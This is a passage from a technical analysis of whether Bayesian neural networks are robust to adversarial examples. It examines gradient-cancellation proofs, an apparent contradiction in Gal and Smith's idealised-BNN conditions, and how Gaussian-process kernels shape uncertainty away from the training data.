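All these functions agree with $g$ on the line, where $t = 0$, whatever the value of $a$. Off the line, they tilt with slope $a$. Since the data provide no evidence about $a$, its posterior is the same as its prior, which we can take to be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.

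Positive outputs mean class 1, so both functions predict class 1 at a point on the line where $g = 3$. With $a = -5$, the predicted class changes once $t$ exceeds 0.6, and with $a = 5$, it changes once $t$ falls below −0.6. Both functions are easy to fool, but in opposite directions, and their slopes cancel in the average, which is 3 at every $t$.

If the curve $\Phi$ turns outputs into probabilities, the averaged probability of class 1 is

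$$\Phi\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{1 + 25t^2}}\right)$$

This is 0.999 on the line, 0.83 at $t = 0.6$ and 0.72 at $t = 1$. It gets closer to 0.5 as $t$ grows but never crosses it, so the predicted class stays the same.

Bortolussi and colleagues trained real networks on data from this line. With 512 hidden units, the average slope perpendicular to the line was 0.12 for an ordinary network and between 0.01 and 0.05 for BNNs trained with HMC, depending on the assumed noise.

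### The proof

The 2020 proof pairs each network that has perpendicular slope $v$ at some point on the surface with a second network that has slope $-v$ there. The second network is the first plus a small bump that is zero everywhere on the surface, and a wide enough network can represent this sum. Both fit the data equally well, so with an uninformative prior they have equal posterior weight and their slopes cancel in the posterior average.

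The weak point is the equal weighting, because even if every network has a mirror image, many more weight settings might slope one way than the other. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that for the gradients to cancel, the networks with a given slope must have the same total probability as those with the opposite slope. They describe the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture, which they then prove for flat surfaces.

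Their proof uses the formula for a GP's posterior mean, which is a weighted sum of kernel values, $\mu(x) = \sum_j c_j\,k(x, x_j)$. The weights $c_j$ depend on the training data but not on $x$. For an RBF kernel, the slope of the mean in a direction $v$ is

$$-\sum_j c_j\,\frac{v \cdot (x - x_j)}{\ell^2}\,k(x, x_j)$$

If $x$ and all the training inputs lie in the subspace and $v$ is perpendicular to it, then $v \cdot (x - x_j) = 0$ for every $j$, so every term is zero, however many training points there are. The kernels of wide, fully connected networks depend only on inner products between inputs, so the same cancellation occurs. The proof carries over to classification, where the posterior mean is still a weighted sum of kernel values.

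Flatness matters here. Suppose the data fill a circle of radius 1 and the observed value is 1 everywhere on it. For a GP with an RBF kernel of lengthscale 1, the posterior mean at distance $r$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2} I_0(r)$, where $I_0$ is a Bessel function. Its outward slope at the circle is −0.55. All the fitted functions agree on the circle, but their slopes do not cancel, because the GP prior favours functions that shrink towards zero away from the data. The slope is harmless in this example because the mean stays positive at every distance, but it shows that smoothness and unlimited data are not enough for cancellation.

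Bortolussi and colleagues expect the gradients to cancel approximately on curved surfaces when only nearby training points influence a prediction, because a small piece of a smooth surface is nearly flat. On the circle, shortening the lengthscale leaves the slope near −0.5 but makes the change over one lengthscale small.

### Which gradient is zero?

The 2020 theorem is about the average of the networks' loss gradients. In the zero-loss setting, each network's gradient is zero, so the average is zero without any cancellation. A loss is never negative, so a point where it is zero is a minimum, and a differentiable function has zero gradient at a minimum. Yet both papers describe individual networks as having zero loss on the surface and a nonzero loss gradient perpendicular to it, which is impossible for a differentiable loss.

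In the two-dimensional example, with squared error and a true value of 3, the function with $a = -5$ has a loss of $25t^2$. Its loss gradient is zero on the line, but moving just over 0.6 off the line changes the predicted class. A zero loss gradient at a data point is therefore not evidence of robustness. The result that Bortolussi and colleagues prove about the gradient of the networks' outputs is the informative one.

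An attacker, however, wants to fool the averaged prediction, so they should follow the gradient of that prediction's loss. Feng and colleagues point out that averaging the networks' separate loss gradients gives a weaker attack when the loss is convex. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class, and its gradient is $-\nabla p / p$. If one network has $p = 0.001$ and another has $p = 0.999$, averaging their loss gradients gives the first network's $\nabla p$ about a thousand times as much weight, so the attack mostly targets a network that is already fooled. The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss gives both networks' $\nabla p$ equal weight.

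The averaged prediction can have a nonzero slope even when the average slope of the outputs is zero, because the S-shaped curve multiplies each network's slope by a factor that depends on its output, and with limited data the outputs differ between networks. But when the data lie in a flat subspace, symmetry rules this out for directions perpendicular to the subspace. Reflecting the input weights of every first-layer unit across the subspace gives a network with the same outputs on the subspace, so it fits the training data equally well. An independent Gaussian prior with equal variances also gives it the same probability as the original. For $x$ in the subspace and $v$ perpendicular to it, the reflected network's output at $x + v$ equals the original network's output at $x - v$. The averaged prediction is therefore the same at $x + v$ and $x - v$, and its slope at $x$ in the direction $v$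 is zero.

This argument holds for any number of training points and any width, as long as the first layer is fully connected and the posterior is exact. So in this special case, even the stronger attack has no perpendicular direction to follow from a point on the subspace.

### From a zero slope to a finite perturbation

A zero slope at one point does not limit how much the prediction can change over a finite distance. For example, the averaged prediction could fall equally steeply on both sides of the surface. If the slope at a point is zero and the second derivative is at most $H$ in size, the output can still change by up to $\tfrac{1}{2}Hr^2$ over a distance $r$. Even with $H = 0.1$, the MNIST attacker's limit of 8.4 allows a change of up to 3.5, enough to flip the sign of the output of 3 in the example above.

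Proofs that small adversarial perturbations do exist also need more than the gradient at the input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) therefore bounds how much the gradient can vary across a ball around the input.

With an RBF kernel and data in a flat subspace, the posterior mean at distance $r$ from the subspace is $e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$ times its value at the nearest point of the subspace. The mean therefore keeps its sign as the input moves perpendicular to the subspace, so under the Gaussian approximation for GP classifiers, the predicted class stays the same however far the input moves. This follows from the shape of the RBF kernel rather than from the zero slope, and it may not hold for the kernels of other wide networks.

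In practice, PGD also often starts from a random point near the image, which is usually off the surface where the slope is zero. Carbone and colleagues note that FGSM could succeed with a tiny gradient whose signs are still meaningful, because it ignores the gradient's size. An attacker can also search without gradients, which the theorem does not protect against.

In practice, a BNN averages a finite number of networks, so its gradients do not cancel exactly. Suppose that 700 pixels are black in all the training images, and that the slope of the output with respect to each of these pixels varies between networks with a standard deviation of 1. If the model averages 100 networks, the averaged slope typically has a magnitude of about 0.08 per pixel. Black pixels can only be brightened, so an attacker who knows these networks can use only the half, about 350, whose slopes have the harmful sign.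 Brightening each of those by 0.3 still changes the averaged output by about 0.3 × 350 × 0.08 ≈ 8, to a linear approximation.

### From the limit to real training sets

With a limited training set, the networks also disagree on the surface itself. Bortolussi and colleagues' theorem holds for any number of training points, but it covers only slopes perpendicular to the surface. The slope along the surface may be nonzero, and an attacker can follow it to a valid image that the model misclassifies, as on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres.

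Real images also lie only approximately in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 of MNIST's 784 dimensions account for 90% of the variance, and 153 account for 95%. For CIFAR-10 the figures are 98 and 216 out of 3,072. Many of the remaining directions still contain a little variation. In those directions the training data constrain the weights, so a reflected network no longer fits exactly as well as the original.

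Neither paper derives how quickly the average gradient shrinks as the data and the width grow. Carbone and colleagues write that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to the limit. They expect high accuracy to be a useful sign of closeness, but this is a conjecture about real networks that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Cancellation compared with rejection

Both arguments rely on disagreement between the networks in the posterior. In the two-dimensional example, the averaged probability at $t = 1$ is 0.72. The model meets Gal and Smith's standard because it avoids a confident error, and a user could reject the input. It also meets Carbone and colleagues' standard because its answer is right. If the posterior contained only the function with $a = -5$, the model would be confidently wrong and both defences would fail.

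Gal and Smith's theorem covers perturbations of any size and any method of search, but the model may be uncertain about every altered input. The cancellation argument, by contrast, is meant to preserve the correct label without rejecting any input, but its theorem shows only that the average gradient is zero at points on the surface.

Carbone and colleagues object that Gal and Smith's conditions require checking a network for all the symmetries of the data. Their own theorem needs no such check, but it requires zero loss on the entire surface, which is just as hard to verify for photographs.

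Feng and colleagues re-tested the experiments. They accept the analysis in the infinite limit but dispute that it explains the robustness the experiments reported. Papers still cite the result as evidence for BNNs. For example, Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, a paper on Bayesian methods for large language models, cite both cancellation papers as strengthening the link between Bayesian inference and robustness. Matthew Wicker is an author of all three papers, and the 2026 paper does not cite Feng and colleagues.

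## Can the conditions of the proof hold together?

Gal and Smith left open whether an idealised BNN exists. A short derivation shows that their conditions, read literally, contradict each other, so no such model can exist.

### A value the prediction can never take

Let ε = 0.1, so that a prediction is confident if it is above 0.9 or below 0.1. The definition of an idealised BNN then requires the following:

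- The averaged prediction $p(x)$ changes continuously with the input.
- Inside the training balls, $p(x)$ is above 0.9 or below 0.1.
- Outside the training balls, the mutual information is strictly above $h(0.1)$.

The averaged prediction goes from 1 to 0 along a straight line from a training input with label 1 to one with label 0, so it is exactly 0.9 at some point $z$ on the line. This point cannot be inside a training ball, because predictions there are above 0.9 or below 0.1. It cannot be outside the balls either, because mutual information there must be above $h(0.1)$. Total entropy is at least as large as mutual information, so it would also have to be above $h(0.1)$, but a prediction of 0.9 has an entropy of exactly $h(0.1)$. Therefore, no continuous model trained on both classes can meet the definition.

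The conditions conflict at the edge of the union of all the balls. Gal and Smith use open balls, which do not include their own surface, so a point on this edge lies outside the union and must have entropy strictly above $h(\varepsilon)$. But every prediction inside the union has entropy below $h(\varepsilon)$, so by continuity the entropy at the edge is at most $h(\varepsilon)$. The union therefore cannot have an edge and must fill the whole input space. Every input would then belong either to the open set where $p > 1 - \varepsilon$ or to the open set where $p < \varepsilon$. Neither set is empty and they don't overlap, but a connected space cannot be split into two such sets.

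This is hard to notice in the published proof because Gal and Smith conclude only that $\varepsilon \le p \le 1 - \varepsilon$ from an entropy strictly above $h(\varepsilon)$, although the strict version, $\varepsilon < p < 1 - \varepsilon$, also follows. Using closed balls would not help, since the argument about $z$ works for regions of any shape, whether or not they include their boundary.

The theorem is still valid as a piece of logic, but no two-class model satisfies its premises.

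### "At least" instead of "above"

The smallest possible fix is to require a mutual information of at least $h(\varepsilon)$ outside the balls. A point on the edge is then allowed, but only if

$$h(\varepsilon) \ge H[y \mid x, \mathcal{D}] \ge I(w; y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \ge h(\varepsilon)$$

All these quantities must be equal. The difference between total entropy and mutual information is the average entropy of the individual networks, so that average must be zero. Every network in the posterior, except for a set with zero probability, must therefore output exactly 0 or 1 at the edge. If the averaged prediction there is 0.9, then 90% of the networks output 1 and 10% output 0.

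Ordinary classifiers cannot output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Their last step, the softmax, turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities, and it reaches 0 or 1 only if the raw outputs are infinite. With two classes and raw outputs that differ by 10, the larger probability is 0.99995. Gal and Smith's definition of an idealised network has the same problem, because it requires outputs of exactly 0 or 1 on the training data, but the problem is harmless there because the training balls exist as long as the averaged prediction at each training input is confident.

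A hard threshold does give exact outputs. Suppose each function in a GP outputs 1 wherever $f(x) > 0$ and 0 everywhere else. Each function now jumps between 0 and 1, but their average can still be continuous. Take an RBF kernel $k$ with a prior variance of 1, one training input $x_1$ with label 1 and one training input $x_0$ with label 0. The standard formula for the probability that three correlated Gaussian variables are all positive gives

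$$p(x) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin k(x, x_1) - \arcsin k(x, x_0)}{\pi - 2\arcsin k(x_1, x_0)}$$

The predictive probability is exactly 1 at $x_1$ and 0 at $x_0$, and it approaches 0.5 far from both. Each function gives probability 0 or 1 at every input, so all the uncertainty is epistemic and the mutual information equals the total entropy everywhere.

Even this model does not quite fit the definition, because its confident region has the wrong shape. The definition requires that region to be exactly the union of the training balls, which are centred on training inputs. If $x_1$ and $x_0$ are two lengthscales apart, the model is confident up to 0.22 lengthscales from $x_1$ in the direction of $x_0$ but up to 0.37 in the opposite direction. A ball around $x_1$ can have a radius of at most 0.22 lengthscales, which leaves some confident inputs outside it. Similarly, a rotation-invariant model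 of Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres would have to be confident exactly as far inwards from each sphere as outwards.

### Replacing the balls with the confident region

The idea behind the theorem doesn't depend on round balls, so we can replace them with the confident region, the set of all inputs where $p(x)$ is above $1 - \varepsilon$ or below $\varepsilon$. This region may consist of many separate connected pieces. The repaired theorem is as follows.

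**Suppose that $p(x)$ is continuous, that each connected piece of the confident region contains a training input that the model classifies correctly, and that every input in the piece truly has the same label as that training input. Then the model makes no confident errors.**

This is true because any input in the confident region can be joined to the training input in its piece by a path that stays inside that piece. If the predicted class changed along the path, the prediction would pass through 0.5 and the path would leave the confident region. The predicted class is therefore the same at both ends. The true label is also the same at both ends by assumption, so the prediction is correct.

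This version has no contradiction at the edge and allows softmax outputs. It also needs no condition on mutual information, because the model is by definition not confident outside the confident region. The remaining assumption, about true labels, comes close to restating the conclusion. It also rules out confident predictions on garbage images, because they have no true label.

Continuity implies only that the predicted class is constant on each piece. This is also true of an ordinary network, but if its confident region stretches across most of the input space, as Salvatore and colleagues' measurements suggest, the true label will not be constant on every piece. Epistemic uncertainty makes it more plausible that the true label is constant on each piece, because it keeps the pieces small and close to the training data.

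The original theorem needs the same assumption. On the spheres, a training ball with a radius above 0.3 would contain points of the other class, which the model would confidently mislabel. The training data do not prevent this for a BNN without built-in symmetry, because a point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.6 away from the nearest training point on the outer sphere.

Gal and Smith define an adversarial example by a change in the predicted class, so the mislabelled points are not adversarial examples of the training point at the centre of the ball. The true label differs at those points, but the prediction is the same. In their proof, they nevertheless describe every input inside a training ball as correctly classified.

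The enlarged training set could supply the missing assumption for valid inputs. If the transformations in $\mathcal{T}$ turn training inputs into every valid input, then the enlarged set contains every valid input, and an idealised network classifies them all correctly by definition. Rotations achieve this on the spheres, but for photographs, assuming that the transformations reach every valid input amounts to assuming perfect generalisation. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), the original version of Gilmer and colleagues' paper, reached a similar conclusion. Its theorem reduces the question of why models are vulnerable to the question of why they make any errors at all, so a successful defence would need better generalisation.

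The repaired theorem does not require Bayesian inference. Smith mentions an alternative from the literature, fitting a simple density function to the training data and rejecting any input that falls outside it. This would also confine the confident region to inputs near the data, but the labels there would still have to be right.

### How far apart are two confident predictions?

Neither version of the theorem gives a minimum size for a change that could fool the model. A continuous prediction can fall from 0.9 to 0.1 over a distance of one millionth. If it does, an attacker could switch the model from confidently predicting one class to confidently predicting the other with an invisible change.

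A limit on the slope rules this out. Suppose the averaged prediction has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, meaning that it never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Moving from a prediction above $1 - \varepsilon$ to one below $\varepsilon$ requires a change of more than $1 - 2\varepsilon$. The distance must therefore satisfy

$$\|x - x'\| > \frac{1 - 2\varepsilon}{L}$$

which is $0.8/L$ for ε = 0.1. If the attacker starts from a training input where the prediction is exactly 1, the distance is more than $0.9/L$.

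The data limit how small $L$ can be. If two training inputs with different labels are a distance $g$ apart and the model fits both perfectly, its prediction has to change by 1 between them, so $L$ is at least $1/g$. The guaranteed distance is then at most $0.8g$. On the spheres, where $g = 0.3$, a model that fits perfectly can guarantee at most 0.24. To cover the MNIST attacker's full 8.4, the closest two images of different digits would have to be at least 10.5 apart.

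This bound holds for any classifier, Bayesian or not, but averaging can help by making the prediction less steep. In the hard-threshold example with the training inputs two lengthscales apart, each function jumps from 1 to 0, but the average never falls faster than 0.53 per lengthscale on the line between the inputs. The bound therefore guarantees that the two confident stretches of that line are at least 1.5 lengthscales apart, and the actual distance is 1.56.

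One half of the relation that Gal and Smith suspected, between a BNN's Lipschitz constant and its uncertainty, follows directly. At distance $r$ from a training input where the prediction is exactly 1, the averaged prediction is at least $1 - Lr$. As long as $Lr$ is at most one half, this gives

$$I(w; y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \le h(Lr)$$

With $L$ = 0.05, for instance, the mutual information one unit away from a training input is at most 0.29 bits. A small Lipschitz constant therefore keeps the two classes well apart but also forces the model to stay confident for some distance around each training input, even where inputs are invalid.

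The proof needs a guarantee that uncertainty rises at least at a certain rate. A Lipschitz constant cannot provide this because it only limits how fast a model's output can change. For example, a model that outputs 1 everywhere has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and is never uncertain.

A small Lipschitz constant may also be hard to get in practice. Arno Blaas and Stephen Roberts studied how the prior affects this constant in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness* (2021). According to Feng and colleagues' summary, small priors gave a three-layer network trained with variational inference a small Lipschitz constant and better robustness, but the network could not fit the data. Large priors had the opposite effect.

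The size of the network could be part of the reason. Smith's thesis discusses a 2021 result by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke that about $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ data points in $d$ dimensions, but a fit with a low Lipschitz constant takes on the order of $nd$. For MNIST's 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, that means about 47 million parameters instead of 60,000. From a rough calculation, Smith suggested that the models of the time might be too small for a robust fit to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but stressed that the result was very recent and needed more research.

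### The assumption of unambiguous data

Gal and Smith assume that no training input has both labels, since otherwise there would be no idealised networks to average. More generally, they want to avoid low predictive probabilities near the training data, because the proof relies on confident predictions there.

The assumption is slightly too weak for an infinite training set. Suppose the transformations can shorten the top bar of a handwritten 7 by any factor without removing it, and each shortened version still counts as a 7. The enlarged training set then contains 7s arbitrarily close to an image with no bar, which is a 1. No image has both labels, but a continuous prediction cannot be 0 for all these 7s and 1 for the image they approach. A continuous model can exist only if no input is a limit of both classes. For the model to have a Lipschitz constant of $L$, the classes must be at least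 $1/L$ apart.

Gal and Smith propose relaxing the assumption by using mutual information. This makes sense for ambiguous digits, which can have high entropy but no mutual information. Such an image can then count as familiar even though its class is uncertain.

But Gal and Smith do not write out the adapted proof, and replacing total entropy with mutual information would not be enough. The original proof uses the fact that a prediction must pass through high entropy to change from one confident class to the other, but it need not pass through high mutual information. Suppose a series of images gradually turns a 1 into a 7. If all the networks agree at each stage, with their predicted probability of a 1 falling from 0.99 through 0.5 to 0.01, the mutual information is zero throughout. A region of low mutual information can therefore contain confident predictions of both classes.

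In the extreme case of an ordinary network with a single setting of its weights, mutual information is zero everywhere, so a test based only on mutual information would never flag an input, adversarial or not. An adapted proof would need another condition to ensure that the networks are right when they agree.

### The theorem as an ideal to approximate

The contradiction at the edge of the balls is not very serious if the idealised BNN is a standard for real models to approximate, as Gal and Smith intended. It depends on requiring the model to switch from confident to sufficiently uncertain over no distance, and an approximate version can allow some distance for the change.

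Suppose we keep the training balls but require a mutual information above $h(\varepsilon)$ only for inputs that are at least a distance $\gamma$ from every ball. In the band between, the averaged prediction can fall from $1 - \varepsilon$ by at most $L\gamma$. If

$$\gamma < \frac{1 - 2\varepsilon}{L}$$

it stays above $\varepsilon$, so the model cannot become confident in the opposite class inside the band. The same holds with the labels reversed. Beyond the band, the original argument applies and the model is not confident in either class. The assumption about true labels is still necessary.

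Softmax networks can satisfy this version in principle. Suppose 81% of the networks give class 1 a probability of 0.95 at the outer edge of the band and the other 19% give it 0.05. The averaged prediction there is then about 0.78, and the mutual information is just above the required 0.47 bits. The averaged prediction only has to fall by about 0.12 across the band, and the condition on $\gamma$ allows a fall of up to 0.8.

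The prior determines whether real networks disagree this much so close to the data. Smith's thesis chapter on idealised BNNs offers an intuition in place of most of the theoretical argument. If the prior makes all functions with a given Lipschitz constant equally likely, uncertainty should grow with distance from the training inputs, because the functions have more room to differ. But Smith warns that the prior implied by a real network's weights and architecture may be far more structured.

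## Does exact Bayesian uncertainty rise away from the data?

Smith's intuition holds for some priors and fails for others, even with exact inference. GPs show this most clearly because their posterior comes from a formula, so approximation errors cannot explain the result. The difference between priors appears even with a single training point.

### One observation under two kernels

Take a GP with an RBF kernel and a prior variance of 1. Suppose we observe, without noise, that the function has the value 3 at a training input, and that positive values mean class 1. At a distance $r$ from the training input, the function's value has a correlation of $\rho = \exp(-r^2/2\ell^2)$ with the observed one. The posterior mean there is $3\rho$ and the variance is $1 - \rho^2$, so the probability of class 1 is

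$$\Phi\left(\frac{3\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

This is 0.99 at one lengthscale, 0.9 at 1.37 lengthscales, 0.66 at two and 0.51 at three. Each function gives a definite class at every input, so all of this uncertainty is epistemic.

With an observed value of 1 instead of 3, the probability already falls to 0.9 at 0.69 lengthscales. For an observed value $y$, the model is confident up to a distance of

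$$\ell\,\sqrt{\ln\left(1 + \frac{y^2}{1.64}\right)}$$

The radius is proportional to the lengthscale but grows very slowly with the strength of the evidence. Even an observation of 10, which would be extremely surprising under this prior, gives a radius of only 2.03 lengthscales. In ordinary classification we learn only the label, not the function's value, so the probability becomes $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$ and the radius shrinks to 0.32 lengthscales.

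With an observed value of 3, an MNIST attacker who can move an input by at most 8.4 can leave the confident region only if the lengthscale is below 6.1. Neighbouring training points make the region larger. If two training inputs with the value 3 are 2.73 lengthscales apart, either one alone would give a probability of 0.9 at the midpoint, but together they give 0.997.

Now replace the RBF kernel with that of a very wide ReLU network. A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Suppose that the network has no biases, the constants that units normally add to their inputs. Multiplying the network's input by a positive number $c$ then multiplies the output of every unit by $c$, so

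$$f(cx) = c\,f(x)$$

The sign of the output is therefore the same along the whole ray from the origin through $x$, so posterior functions that agree on the label at $x$ also agree everywhere else on the ray. If the model is confident about a digit, it is equally confident about the same digit dimmed to a thousandth of its brightness, which looks black. Gal and Smith would count the dimmed image as an adversarial example because a black image has no sensible class, and here it arises under exact inference.

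The mean and standard deviation of $f(cx)$ both grow in proportion to $c$. The class probability depends only on their ratio, so the growing standard deviation does not make the classification more uncertain.

If the input moves sideways instead, only the angle matters. For one infinitely wide hidden layer, the correlation between the function's values at two inputs separated by an angle $\theta$ is

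$$\rho = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

This is about 0.995 at 0.1 radian (6°) and 0.318 at a right angle. The class probability follows from $\rho$ as before, which gives these limits for a probability of at least 0.9:

| What we know at the training input | RBF kernel: confident up to | ReLU kernel, no biases: confident within |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 0.32 lengthscales | 19°, at any distance |
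| The value 1 | 0.69 lengthscales | 41°, at any distance |
| The value 3 | 1.37 lengthscales | 82°, at any distance |

Under the RBF kernel the confident region is a ball, and under the ReLU kernel it is a cone that never ends.

The problem is worse for images because pixel values are never negative. The angle between two images is therefore at most 90°, and their correlation under this kernel is at least 0.318. As a result, after a single observation of 3, the model gives *every possible image* a probability of at least 0.84 of being in class 1. With a second hidden layer, the minimum correlation rises to 0.49 and the minimum probability to 0.96. Training images of the other class would lower many of these probabilities, but an image's distance from the data would not lower them.

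### What biases change

A network with biases no longer satisfies $f(cx) = c\,f(x)$. In the first layer, adding biases is equivalent to giving every input an extra coordinate with a constant value. Moving an input outwards along a ray now changes its angle to the other extended inputs, so the functions can disagree to some extent.

They do not have much room, though, because the constant coordinate matters less as the input grows. If a training input's length equals the constant, the angle never exceeds 45° however far we move outwards from it, and the correlation never falls below 0.755 if we leave out the output unit's bias. The class probability then tends to 0.9997 for an observed value of 3, and to 0.88, just below the threshold for confidence, for an observed value of 1. If the training input is ten times as long as the constant, the limiting angle is only 6°, and moving outwards hardly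 reduces confidence.

Single networks behave even worse far from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray, under a very mild condition. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear, apart from a constant, in each. Any ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the output for each class changes at a constant rate, so the class with the highest rate pulls ahead without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1.

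An input need not be very far from the data for a network to be overconfident about it. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled inputs are not valid images, since pixel values cannot exceed 1, and they point out that their theorem does not apply directly to a bounded domain. But when they moved the scaled inputs back into the valid range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of them on every dataset.

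They also proved a contrasting result for radial basis function networks, which Gal and Smith had named as a possible alternative to BNNs. For two classes, the confidence is guaranteed to be at most 0.9 if the input is at least

$$\ell\,\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{A}{0.59}\right)}$$

from every training point, where $\ell$ is the width of the units' response and $A$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' output weights. This distance is $2.4\,\ell$ for $A = 10$ and $4.4\,\ell$ for $A = 10{,}000$. So even a large network of this kind becomes uncertain within a few widths of the data, without any averaging.

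### How much averaging helps far away

A Bayesian average of ReLU networks need not approach full confidence, because different networks may favour different classes along the same ray. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed two-class networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. They used the standard approximation for the averaged probability,

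$$p \approx s\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}v}}\right)$$

where $s$ is the logistic curve and $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the network's output. Far along a ray, $m$ grows linearly with distance and $v$ grows quadratically. The fraction therefore settles at a constant, and the confidence tends to a limit below 1.

That limit can still be high. If the output rises by an average of 3 per unit of distance, with a standard deviation of 1 across networks, confidence tends to 0.992. With a standard deviation of 3, it tends to 0.83. The limit falls below 0.9 only if the standard deviation is at least 73% of the mean slope.

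Kristiadi and colleagues proved that uncertainty about the last layer's weights alone is enough to keep the limit below 1. Their bound in this case is

$$s\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the last layer's weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is their variance in the direction in which they vary least. More data usually reduce this variance, which pushes the bound closer to 1.

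Kristiadi and colleagues scaled noise images by a factor of 100 in experiments with pairs of classes. Ordinary networks averaged at least 98.8% confidence on these images, and a Laplace approximation on the last layer reduced this to 51–68%. It also reduced average confidence on valid test images, from 94–100% to 67–81%. The method didn't always work with more classes. On the full ten-class MNIST, average confidence on noise scaled by 2,000 was still 99.9%. Kristiadi and colleagues had also tuned the prior variance on noise images, so the low confidence on noise did not come from the Bayesian treatment alone.

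A later paper by the same three authors tries to remove the remaining confidence: Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, add a GP to the output of a trained BNN. This GP corresponds to infinitely many ReLU units whose kinks, the points where they switch on, are spread evenly from the origin to infinity. The further out an input lies, the more units have switched on. For one input dimension, the added variance at a distance $d$ from the origin is

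$$\frac{\sigma^2 d^3}{3}$$

where $\sigma^2$ sets the overall scale. The variance now grows faster than the square of the mean, so the prediction tends to equal probabilities for all classes. Infinite width alone would not achieve this. The kernel of an ordinary infinitely wide ReLU network also has a variance that grows only quadratically.

Confidence can fall slowly. For a mean slope of 3 and $\sigma^2 = 1$, and ignoring the BNN's own variance, it is still 0.93 at a distance of 10 and 0.70 at a distance of 100. The added variance is also tiny close to the data, which Kristiadi and colleagues place near the origin. In their version for many input dimensions, which averages over the dimensions, moving every input value from 0 to 0.3 adds a variance of only 0.009, so it would hardly affect an attack that makes small changes.

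To improve the uncertainty nearer to the data, Kristiadi and colleagues added the same kind of GP to the hidden layers, where an input may be far from the training data even if its pixels are not. They measured the share of outliers the model accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of valid images. On MNIST, the share fell from 24.8% to 3.9%. On CIFAR-10, it barely changed, from 29.8% to 29.6%, but it fell to 24.2% when they also tuned the method on noise images. They explain that a single scale per layer cannot give high variance to outliers and low variance to training images that lie close to them. Adversarial examples would be an extreme case of this problem.

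### Which networks behave like an RBF kernel?

D'Angelo and Henning examined several kernels with exact inference to find out when a GP's uncertainty reflects the distribution of the training data. For the RBF kernel they gave an explanation in terms of density. The posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ is

$$v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*, x_i)$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ depend on the training inputs and on $x_*$. The first term is constant for an RBF kernel. The second looks like a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each training point and adds up the bumps. Roughly speaking, uncertainty is then a constant minus the density of the data.

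The analogy is looser than this suggests. D'Angelo and Henning state that the weights $\beta_i$ are never negative, but they can be. With noise-free training points at 0 and $\ell$ on a line, the weight of the first point for a prediction at $2\ell$ is −0.37. The variance at a noise-free training point is also zero however many neighbours the point has. The variance tracks density closely when the observations are very noisy, because each training point then contributes separately. With little noise, it mainly reflects whether *any* training point is nearby. That suits Gal and Smith's argument well, since their training balls are also defined by distance.

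Neither version of the explanation works for ReLU kernels, because the prior variance depends on the length of the input vector and the kernel does not fall steadily with distance. D'Angelo and Henning drew 20 training points from two clusters in a plane and treated the task as regression, which allows exact inference. Every architecture they tried fitted the data well. With the RBF kernel, uncertainty was low only around the two clusters, but with ReLU networks it was also low in parts of the plane without data. A second test used two concentric rings of data, a two-dimensional analogue of Gilmer and colleagues' spheres. With ReLU networks, uncertainty did not rise in the empty centre or in the gap between the rings.

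Other activations can bring a network close to the RBF kernel. For one infinitely wide hidden layer with cosine activations and $d$ input dimensions, the kernel is

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\left(e^{-\sigma_w^2\|x-x'\|^2/2d} + e^{-\sigma_w^2\|x+x'\|^2/2d\,-\,2\sigma_b^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the prior variances of the weights (before the usual correction for width) and of the biases. The first exponential is an RBF kernel with a lengthscale of $\sqrt{d}/\sigma_w$. The second usually has little effect. The constant $\sigma_b^2$ comes from the output unit's bias, which all inputs share, so the values at distant inputs stay correlated. If the two classes are balanced, the data pull this bias towards zero and the predictions far away still return to about one half.

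With $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, the formula gives a lengthscale of $\sqrt{784} = 28$ for MNIST, more than three times the distance that the attacker can move. So even a network with the right type of kernel may barely become uncertain within the attacker's range.

Networks of radial basis function units can also fail Gal and Smith's definition without making confident errors far from the data. If the prior places the units' centres around the origin, few units respond to distant inputs, so the variance of the output shrinks there. Without an output bias, every function's value tends to zero. With the curve $\Phi$ as the last step, every network's prediction then tends to 0.5 and the mutual information tends to zero.

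To check whether these results depend on infinite width, D'Angelo and Henning also sampled from finite BNNs with HMC. The uncertainty maps resembled those of the corresponding GPs even at moderate widths, and the results for classification were similar to those for regression. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), an earlier workshop paper, had already reported the agreement with GPs for ReLU networks. All of these HMC experiments used low-dimensional toy data.

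### On images, the RBF kernel loses its advantage

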